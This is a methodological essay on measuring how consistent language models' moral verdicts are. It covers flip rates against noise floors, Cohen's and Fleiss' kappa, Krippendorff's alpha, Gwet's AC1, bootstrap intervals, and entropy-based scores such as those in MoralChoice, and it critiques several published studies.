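Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured flips and a noise floor on their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B at temperature 0.4. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. It judged each original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. The researchers dropped 40 dilemmas where the three runs gave three different verdicts.

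Each model then judged 11 edited versions of every post once, for about 129,000 judgments in all. Three versions had the small surface edits, and two had point-of-view edits, which retold the story in neutral first-person or third-person language. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a sentence saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted.

| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Published noise floor |
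|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, verdicts held up under surface edits but flipped under a point-of-view edit.

The persuasion results need a different interpretation, because a report of what other people thought is some evidence, and a model may be right to give it weight. Adding social disapproval raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 points. Having the narrator claim to have done nothing wrong also raised that share, by 1.9 points, although this edit was meant to lower it.

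A flip can be a small or a large change. Moving from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" counts the same as clearing the narrator. Across all content edits, 58 percent of flips switched between blaming and clearing the narrator. The share was 28 percent for GPT-4.1 and 78 percent for Qwen. Two models with similar flip rates could therefore differ a good deal in how much their flips would matter to the person asking.

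### Do surface edits stay within the noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare two percentages that count different things when they conclude that surface edits, with a flip rate of 7.5 percent, fall largely within the noise floor of 8.3 percent. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1 percent of the original posts and has a floor of 3.9 percent, so the floor is the share of dilemmas where three runs did not all agree. Three runs have more chances to produce a disagreement than one, and a flip is a disagreement between just one run of the edited text and the majority of three runs of the original.

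We can work out how many flips resampling alone would cause. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts on a dilemma and gives the less likely one with probability $q$. Three runs fail to agree with probability $3q(1-q)$. A fourth run of the same text differs from the majority of the first three with probability $q(1-q)\left[1 + 4q(1-q)\right]$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{1 + 4q(1-q)}{3}$$

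which is one third when $q$ is close to zero and two thirds when $q$ is one half. Whatever the mix of easy and hard dilemmas, resampling should therefore produce flips at between one third and two thirds of the published floor.

| Model | Flips expected from resampling alone | Flips under surface edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |
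| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |

For three of the four models, surface edits changed more verdicts than resampling can explain. The exception is DeepSeek, whose flip rate falls within the range expected from resampling. The flip rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even their published noise floors, which is not visible in the four-model average. Across all four models, the excess is between 2 and 5 points.

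The calculation assumes two possible verdicts, but the models could choose from five. If a model spread its answers widely over several of them, resampling could cause more flips than two thirds of the floor. That seems to have been rare, since few dilemmas produced three different verdicts in three runs. Some of the excess may also come from edits that removed something relevant, like the narrator's height and weight in the post about body image. So the models seem to react weakly to surface edits, and some of these reactions may be justified.

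A cleaner design scores the repeated baseline the same way as the edited version. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models that had to choose which of two groups of people to save. Each model answered every comparison eight times, then eight more times in a second baseline run. Between the two runs, the modal choice changed in 1.8 percent of comparisons on average, from none for Llama 3.3 to 4.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. The overall rate of choosing one group moved by 1.1 points between the baselines, and by 15 points when a short cue in favor of one group was added. These two shifts can be compared directly because both measure the same rate over the same number of trials.

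### Why retelling the story flips more verdicts

The 24.3 percent flip rate for point-of-view edits is far above any version of the noise floor, but it is less clear that the change in point of view caused the flips. Reddit posts are already in the first person, so the first-person edit mostly removed the forum's slang, for example by replacing its acronym for the question with "Am I at fault". It still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person edit. Both edits also came with new instructions and answer labels, so the 6-point difference between them may be a better guide to the effect of point of view, though their labels also differed from each other.

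The edits also differ in size. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva limited most surface edits to about a tenth of the text, while a third-person retelling can alter nearly every sentence. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that larger edits flipped more answers even when the meaning stayed the same. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5 to 60 percent.

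Yang and colleagues argue that resampling is too weak a baseline for testing whether one particular feature of a text matters. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They also tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, using two Llama models. Fourteen showed an effect beyond resampling, but only two of those also showed an effect beyond a paraphrase of similar size. Yang and colleagues note that the comparisons with resampling and with paraphrasing used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from fourteen to two.

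The right baseline depends on the question. Resampling is enough to test whether wording matters at all. To show that point of view matters more than other changes in wording, van Nuenen and Sachdeva would need to compare their retellings with equally extensive rewrites that keep the original narrator, instructions and labels.

### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for a verdict, without changing the stories. Their standard prompt put the instructions and the dilemma in one message and asked for the verdict first, then an explanation. One variant asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions. The third, unstructured variant contained only the dilemma, and a language model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts.

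| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts when asked the same question again, but it also changed the most verdicts when the instructions were moved. A low noise floor evidently doesn't guarantee stability under other changes. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but the templates show that they were also shortened, so the move may not fully explain the changed verdicts.

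These rates come from 100 unedited posts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose 25 for each of four verdicts that GPT-4.1 had given. In the full collection, more than half of the baseline verdicts are that the other party is to blame, and those are the hardest to flip. The balanced sample therefore has a larger share of fragile cases, which raises its flip rates and presumably its noise floor. The paper bases its claim that the choice of protocol matters more than any edit to the story on rates from two different mixes of dilemmas. The claim may be true, but the 22.8 percent here isn't directly comparable to the 24.3 percent for point-of-view edits.

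The 55 percent flip rate for unstructured prompts includes replies that gave no verdict. Those made up 21 percent of the unstructured replies, so actual changes of verdict account for roughly 34 points. Many of the changes favored the narrator. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent under the standard prompt to 9.2 percent under unstructured prompts. Across all the protocol comparisons, 1,715 changes cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed, and 395 went the other way. The flip rate doesn't show this imbalance because it counts changes in either direction equally.

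### Uncertain dilemmas flip more often

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdicts flip more often after an edit on dilemmas where its answers already vary between identical runs. They sampled 200 dilemmas 15 times each and calculated the normalized entropy of the answers, which runs from 0 when every verdict is the same to 1 when all five possible verdicts are equally common. To keep the two measurements separate, they used runs 2 to 15 for the entropy and counted flips against run 1. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71, but the method behind the lower figures is clearer.

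Some of that correlation is inevitable. A fitted curve in the paper predicts a flip rate of 35 to 55 percent at an entropy of 0.4. With five possible verdicts, that entropy corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two of them, and two samples from such a split disagree 45 percent of the time without any edit. At an entropy of 0.05, the curve predicts 15 to 25 percent, while resampling a similar two-way split would give about 3 percent. If these predictions are right, the flips in high-entropy dilemmas could be mostly noise, and the edits affect verdicts most clearly in dilemmas where the model's original verdicts varied little.

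Flip rates also vary with the original verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that verdicts blaming the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time, those blaming the narrator 29.8 percent, those blaming everyone 50.6 percent and those blaming no one 54 percent. The order is plausible, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which elsewhere gives 30.2 percent for verdicts blaming no one. The paper also reports an overall flip rate of 12.4 percent, but since 55.6 percent of baseline verdicts blamed the other party, the rates above imply an overall rate of at least 18 percent.

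### Shifts that a flip rate misses

A flip rate based on modal verdicts counts a change only when a different verdict becomes the most likely one. If a rewording lowered the probability of "wrong" from 0.95 to 0.55, the modal verdict would stay the same, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as a flip. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, scores that compare the probabilities directly detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed.

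A model that is close to undecided on many dilemmas will tend to have a high flip rate, even if rewording changes its probabilities very little. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that flip rates generally rose with the share of dilemmas on which a model's probability was within 0.1 of an even split. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions. They were decisive on the original dilemmas but often reversed their judgments when a variant added emotional or consequentialist considerations. Those variants changed what was at stake, so the reversals may have been reasonable.

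Flip rates can reveal changes that don't show up in overall rates of choice. In the experiment by Blandfort and colleagues, DeepSeek's most frequent choice changed in 4.3 percent of repeated comparisons, while its overall rate of choosing one group moved by only 1.4 percentage points, probably because changes in opposite directions canceled out.

A lower flip rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands the dilemmas better. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put arbitrary example answers in the untrained Gemma model's prompt, reversing the options changed only 4.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios. That was lower than the rate their training on moral arguments achieved. On a separate test, the same examples made the model slightly more likely to side with whoever was telling the story.

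## Agreement corrected for chance

A model that answers "wrong" to every dilemma has a flip rate of zero without judging any of them. A model that ignores the text and answers "wrong" at random 95 percent of the time has a flip rate below 10 percent, because two of its answers match with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses the same figures to show that 90 percent agreement between two raters can be slightly below the level expected by chance.

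*Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond what the overall frequencies of the verdicts would produce by luck. Statisticians developed coefficients to measure it among human raters, such as doctors reading the same scans. Researchers apply these coefficients to a language model by treating each wording, or each repeated run, as a rater.

### Four coefficients

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 all have the form

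$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The main difference is in how they define $p_e$, as Gwet (2008) explains in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*.

*Cohen's kappa* compares two wordings, A and B. If $p_{Ak}$ is the share of dilemmas that received verdict $k$ under wording A, and $p_{Bk}$ the share under B, then

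$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Chance agreement is how often the verdicts would match if the model kept its verdict frequencies under each wording but assigned the verdicts to dilemmas at random.

*Fleiss' kappa* allows any number $r$ of wordings or runs. If $r_{ik}$ of them gave verdict $k$ on dilemma $i$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of all answers with that verdict, then for $n$ dilemmas

$$p_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

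Here $p_a$ is the same pairwise agreement as for flip rates, averaged over the dilemmas.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. With two wordings and two possible verdicts, the formula in Krippendorff's *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) reduces to

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(N-1)\,m}{N_1 N_2}$$

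where $N$ is the total number of answers, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers with each verdict, and $m$ is the number of dilemmas on which the wordings disagree. On an ordered scale, alpha gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters score 12 cases from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as mere names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are evenly spaced numbers.

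*Gwet's AC1* uses, for $K$ possible verdicts,

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

With two verdicts, this is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are "wrong".

| Coefficient | Number of wordings or runs | Missing answers | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Drop the dilemma | With weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Drop the dilemma | No |
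| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Needs at least two answers per dilemma | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Not in the form above | Through a weighted version, AC2 |

Models sometimes refuse to answer or return something unusable, so the third column matters. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the ratings at random in simulations for *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. Fleiss' kappa came out 24 to 26 percent too low, while alpha was off by less than 1 percent. With complete data, the two were almost identical. But refusals are probably not random. If a model refuses the dilemmas on which its verdicts would vary most, even alpha will make it look too consistent.

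### Two test sets with the same raw agreement

Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, each in two wordings, and gives matching verdicts on 94 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Mostly "wrong" | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" under both wordings | 92 | 47 |
| "Wrong" under A only | 3 | 3 |
| "Wrong" under B only | 3 | 3 |
| "Not wrong" under both | 2 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
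| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In the first set, 95 percent of the verdicts under each wording are "wrong". Kappa is therefore $(0.94 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) = 0.37$, while AC1 is $(0.94 - 0.095)/(1 - 0.095) = 0.93$.

Kappa is low because the "not wrong" verdicts often change when the question is reworded. The model gave five of them under wording A, and only two stayed the same under B. Of the 95 "wrong" verdicts, 92 stayed the same. When both wordings have the same verdict frequencies, as here, kappa equals the sum of these two proportions minus one, or $0.40 + 0.97 - 1 = 0.37$. In the evenly split set, each verdict stays the same 94 percent of the time. Someone told "not wrong" by the first model has good reason to doubt it, even though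 the raw agreement is 94 percent.

AC1 is high because Gwet treats chance differently. Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right category or guesses by tossing a fair coin. If at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are split, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of verdicts that are "wrong". Chance agreement is half of that, $2\pi(1-\pi)$. When nearly every verdict is "wrong", the formula implies that the AI model hardly ever guesses.

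Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is also how often two independent raters with those frequencies would disagree. For a given level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa falls. The model that answers "wrong" at random 95 percent of the time has an expected kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each call 90 percent of cases positive but never call the same case negative. Their agreement of 80 percent is the lowest possible with those frequencies, yet AC1 is 0.76, whereas kappa is −0.11.

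Gwet criticizes kappa because it can be very low even when raters almost always agree. In one of his examples, two raters agree on 94.4 percent of 125 cases, but Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive. However, the raters disagreed on all seven cases that either of them called negative, so a value near zero seems a fair description of how well they identify negatives.

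AC1 assumes that more evenly split ratings involve more guessing, which is hard to defend for moral verdicts. If a researcher picks half the dilemmas to be clearly wrong and half to be clearly acceptable, a model that never guesses should split its verdicts evenly, while a model that ignores the dilemmas can easily produce a lopsided split. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varies less than kappa from sample to sample when samples are small and category frequencies are skewed. That stability is a practical advantage, but AC1 estimates a different quantity from kappa.

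### When the verdict never changes

None of these coefficients gives a useful score to the model that always answers "wrong". For kappa, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so the coefficient is $0/0$, which is undefined. Alpha is also undefined. AC1 gives the model a perfect score of 1, even though correcting for chance was supposed to prevent such a model from scoring well.

If the model's only "not wrong" verdict is on one dilemma under wording B, raw agreement is 99 percent and AC1 is 0.99, but kappa and alpha are both exactly 0. Kappa is always 0 when the verdict varies under only one of the two wordings, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where one human annotator gave every case in some subsets the same label.

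A published kappa of zero can be misleading. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed in all 14 cases. Complete agreement makes kappa either 1 or undefined, so the zero was probably a software default for an undefined value. Alpha can also be negative for the cases on which raters agree most, as it was in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) for four models whose replies almost never moved beyond the lowest stage of recognizing that a user was delusional.

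An undefined kappa at least doesn't mislead readers. As with paraphrase tests, the remedy is to include dilemmas that should receive different verdicts. Researchers should also publish the full table of counts with any coefficient.

### Easy and hard dilemmas

Suppose a model is certain about easy dilemmas, half of which it calls "wrong" and half "not wrong", and tosses a coin on hard ones. If a share $h$ of the test set is hard, two runs agree on $1 - h/2$ of the dilemmas on average, and chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then

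$$\frac{(1 - h/2) - 0.5}{0.5} = 1 - h$$

Kappa is 0.9 when 10 percent of the dilemmas are hard and 0.5 when 50 percent are, although the model treats each kind of dilemma the same way in both cases. AC1 gives the same values here because the verdicts are evenly split, so switching coefficients doesn't help. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, treated five models as raters and found an alpha of 0.78 over 100 scenarios but only 0.08 on the 21 on which the models disagreed.

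Differences in how often each verdict occurs can distort comparisons of alpha, even within one study. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models labeled arguments from several genres, three times each. The imbalance lowered alpha in the genres where one label dominated, although raw agreement was highest there.

Kappa also depends on the number of possible verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-form replies into five verdicts, kappa was 0.57. Merging the verdicts into two, according to whether the narrator was to blame, raised it to 0.76 for the same replies. Their structured protocols agreed with each other 67.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the two people did with five verdicts (66.1 percent), but had a slightly lower kappa of 0.55. Kappas from different test sets therefore can't be ranked against each other.

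### Does "chance" make sense for one model?

*Multi-Label Agreement* points out that nobody observes chance agreement directly. It is calculated from an assumption about how raters would assign labels if they had no real agreement. We can imagine two people guessing, but when one model is asked repeatedly, every answer is a random draw, even on dilemmas where the model is nearly certain. It is therefore unclear which of its answers count as guesses.

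Kappa has another interpretation that doesn't require guessing. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers "wrong" to dilemma $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all dilemmas. For repeated runs with two possible verdicts, Fleiss' kappa approaches

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

as the test set grows. The numerator measures how much the probability differs between dilemmas, and the denominator is the total variance of a single verdict. Kappa is therefore the share of the variation in verdicts that depends on which dilemma the model is judging. It is 0 for a model that ignores the dilemma and 1 for a model that has a fixed verdict on each dilemma but doesn't give the same one to all.

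This is worth measuring, but unlike a flip rate, it doesn't measure how likely someone is to get a different verdict by asking again. Alpha also requires more than one dilemma. For the single dilemma about Dana and her friend's husband, alpha would be exactly zero however the four wordings split, because observed and expected disagreement would be calculated from the same four verdicts.

### Thresholds from human raters

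Many researchers treat 0.8 as the minimum for good reliability. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applied Krippendorff's criteria to 46 models, comparing each with human experts. It rated a model reliable if alpha was at least 0.80, tentative from 0.67 to 0.79, and unreliable below that. On another common scale, by Landis and Koch, kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary.

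The bands for kappa don't apply to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so agreement on the same diagnoses would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

Even for kappa, a fixed threshold is stricter for some test sets than for others. A kappa of 0.8 requires 90 percent raw agreement when verdicts are evenly split, as in the example above, but 98.1 percent when 95 percent of verdicts are "wrong."

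When two people separately reach the same verdict, their agreement is some evidence that another reader would reach it too. Agreement between repeated runs of one model shows only that the model repeats itself, because the runs share the same training and biases.

Some models pass the threshold easily. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict the answers of 340 survey respondents, ten times each with the same prompt. Alpha was 0.97 or 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on both questions tested, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three older open models each judge other models' text three times. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models checked summaries for factual errors and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations.

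To measure the effect of rewording, comparing alpha across wordings with the model's alpha across identical runs is more useful than comparing it with 0.8. If alpha is 0.75 across identical runs and 0.73 across wordings, rewording has added little disagreement, even though both values are below 0.8. If the values are 0.98 and 0.82, both are above 0.8, but the wording clearly matters.

### Putting an interval around a coefficient

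A coefficient from 100 dilemmas is an estimate, and it can be very imprecise when the verdicts are lopsided. Zapf and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data. The researcher draws 100 dilemmas at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All the verdicts on a dilemma are kept together. The researcher then recalculates the chance agreement and the coefficient, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95 percent of these coefficients is the 95 percent confidence interval.

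This gives an interval for kappa of about 0.78 to 0.96 for the evenly split set above and about −0.04 to 0.74 for the mostly "wrong" set. Only two dilemmas in the mostly "wrong" set received "not wrong" under both wordings. About 13 percent of the new samples contain neither of them, and kappa in those samples is zero or slightly negative. The estimate of 0.37 is therefore a very poor guide to how the model would do on similar dilemmas.

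The bootstrap should draw whole dilemmas rather than individual answers. Ten runs on 100 dilemmas produce 1,000 answers, but the ten answers to one dilemma are closely related and aren't independent evidence. Krippendorff's own bootstrap method draws pairs of ratings without keeping each case together, and holds the expected disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues simulated it with 100 cases, its 95 percent intervals typically contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time.

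Related dilemmas should stay together as well. Three of Madur's 21 disputed scenarios were versions of one case with different people, so Madur repeated the analysis by drawing whole groups of related scenarios. The interval hardly changed, but it could change a lot in a test set built from many variants of a few stories.

Resampling only the dilemmas leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of wordings. Gwet's *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) makes the same point about human raters, who are usually a sample from a larger group. A confidence interval based on two wordings therefore applies only to those two. To draw a conclusion about rewording in general, a researcher needs more wordings of each dilemma and has to resample those too.

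## Entropy and divergence between verdict distributions

Unlike kappa and alpha, entropy can describe how a model judges a single dilemma. It measures how spread out the verdicts are, using the probability of every verdict and not only the most common one.

For verdicts with probabilities $p_v$, the entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948 is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where a verdict with probability zero adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Two equally likely verdicts have an entropy of 1 bit, an 80 to 20 split has 0.72 bits, and a verdict that never changes has none. For free-form answers, researchers can compute the same sum over groups of answers that mean the same thing.

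With $K$ possible verdicts, entropy can be at most $\log K$, and *normalized entropy* divides by this maximum. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the Reddit dilemmas, normalized entropy averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. These numbers are small partly because there were five possible verdicts. An even split between two of the five scores only 0.43, whereas in a test with two possible verdicts it would score 1. A model that split evenly between two verdicts on one dilemma in ten and never varied on the rest would average 0.043, the same as GPT-4.1.

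### Wavering, or sensitive to wording?

The probability of "wrong" for Dana was 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 under wordings A to D, which averages 0.7. If a researcher pools the answers to all four wordings, the entropy is $H(0.7) = 0.881$ bits. Within the separate wordings it is 0.469, 0.722, 0.881 and 0.722 bits, an average of 0.699. The difference is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z=1}^{n} H(p_z) = 0.881 - 0.699 = 0.183$$

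Here $p_z$ is the distribution of verdicts under wording $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions. The last digit reflects rounding. The divergence is how much our uncertainty about the verdict falls, on average, when we learn which wording the model received. It is zero only if every wording has the same distribution.

Pooled entropy alone can't distinguish a model whose verdicts vary when the same question is repeated from one whose verdicts change only when the question is reworded. The last two rows of this table show invented models with the same pooled entropy.

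| Model | Probability of "wrong" under A, B, C, D | Pooled entropy | Average within wordings | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana example | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.699 | 0.183 |
| Wavering | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Firm but sensitive | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024), a paper on classification tasks, defines a model's sensitivity to its prompt as the normalized entropy of its predictions across rephrasings. This score isolates the effect of rephrasing if the model always makes the same prediction for the same text, but otherwise it also includes random variation.

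### Comparing two distributions

Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from one distribution to another:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how much evidence an answer drawn from $p$ gives, on average, that it came from $p$ rather than $q$. Swapping the two distributions can change the value. For Dana, $D(A \,\|\, C)$ is 1.15 bits and $D(C \,\|\, A)$ is 1.49 bits.

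The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each wording's verdict distribution to the pooled distribution, so a researcher can see which wordings contribute most. For Dana, wording C contributes two thirds of the total.

Averaging over many wordings can also hide one that produces unusual verdicts. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), which tests models on strategic games told through different stories, therefore uses the largest divergence between any two framings. Its robustness score is 1 minus the ratio of that divergence to the maximum possible. For Dana, A and C are furthest apart, at 0.296 bits, so the score would be 0.70. The maximum divergence between two distributions is 1 with base-2 logarithms, which *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) uses, but about 0.693 with natural logarithms.

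Subtracting the noise floor from a flip rate is a similar calculation that uses disagreement between two random answers instead of entropy. Entropy-based scores are more sensitive to changes near certainty, where a verdict that almost never occurred starts to occur regularly. If rewording moves the probability of "wrong" from 0.50 to 0.60, or from 0.01 to 0.11, the excess disagreement is 1 percentage point either way, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007 bits for the first change and 0.037 bits for the second.

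### MoralChoice

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues first applied this way of separating uncertainty from inconsistency to moral judgment, in a survey called MoralChoice. They gave 28 models 687 dilemmas with a clearly preferable action, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each offered two possible actions. Three annotators checked that one action was preferable in the clear dilemmas. To create the ambiguous ones, the researchers wrote 100 by hand, had a model generate about 2,000 in the same style, and removed duplicates and incoherent cases.

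The study used six forms of each dilemma, combining three question templates with both orders of the two actions. One template asked for a letter, another for the chosen action written out, and the third for a yes or no answer to a comparison of the two actions. At temperature 1, each model answered each form five times for the clear dilemmas and ten times for the ambiguous ones.

The average entropy within these forms is the *question-form-specific action entropy*, or QF-E. *Question-form consistency*, or QF-C, is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The entropy of the pooled answers therefore splits exactly into two parts:

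$$H(\bar p) = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

The split revealed two patterns among six small models that seemed unusually uncertain about the clear dilemmas. Three, from OpenAI, were fairly certain under each question form but changed their answers between forms. Scherrer and colleagues read the responses and found that the order of the actions and the choice of template both caused these changes. The other three, from Google and the research project BigScience, were uncertain under every form.

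Most models were uncertain on the ambiguous dilemmas, as the researchers expected. But seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average pooled entropy of about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to choosing one action about 80 percent of the time. Most of the seven had been trained on human preferences or undergone other safety procedures, and Scherrer and colleagues suggest that this training gave them preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases. The survey can't confirm this, because the models also differed in size and in many other ways.

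Low entropy doesn't make a verdict sensible. In one of the clear dilemmas, a card player can cheat by dealing from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven of the 28 models chose to do so at least 75 percent of the time.

MoralChoice also has a lenient standard for consistency. Scherrer and colleagues classify a model as consistent if its QF-C is above 0.6 and as certain if its QF-E is below 0.7. Suppose a model chooses whichever action comes first 85 percent of the time and otherwise ignores the dilemma. It would favor one action by 85 to 15 under three question forms and the other action by 85 to 15 under the other three. Its QF-C and QF-E would both be 0.61, so it would count as both consistent and certain, which is why the full values are more informative than the categories.

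The six forms changed the question and the answer options but not the story, so QF-C doesn't measure how models respond to a paraphrased dilemma. The researchers also set the probability of each action to 0.5 when a model gave no valid answer to a form. A model that refused to answer would look the same as one that was perfectly undecided.

### What later studies changed

Newer models are much more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* put 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models, using the same six question forms and collecting ten answers to each. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the action that broke a moral rule was below 0.5, and for newer releases it was often below 0.25. In 2023, many models had been close to 0.5. The choice of dilemmas may explain part of the difference. The study kept only those in which annotators agreed that exactly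 one action broke the rule, which gave models a clear rule to follow that some of the original dilemmas lacked.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used the pooled entropy from MoralChoice to measure how consistently four models answered when asked about each scenario six times. All four were generally consistent, though OpenAI's o3 varied most. This is a narrower use of the score, which Scherrer and colleagues designed to also capture variation between question forms.

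Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, wrote 1,079 dilemmas with the help of GPT-4o. Each has six possible actions, one for each of six moral values, such as care, loyalty or authority. They define a model's preference for an action $a$ by adding up its probability over all rephrasings $\pi$ of the dilemma:

$$p_M(a \mid x) = \sum_\pi p_\theta(a \mid \pi(x, A))$$

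where $A$ is the set of actions. Nobody can list every rephrasing, so they sampled them and also randomized the order of the actions. The total isn't a probability until someone divides it by the number of rephrasings, but that doesn't affect which action comes out ahead.

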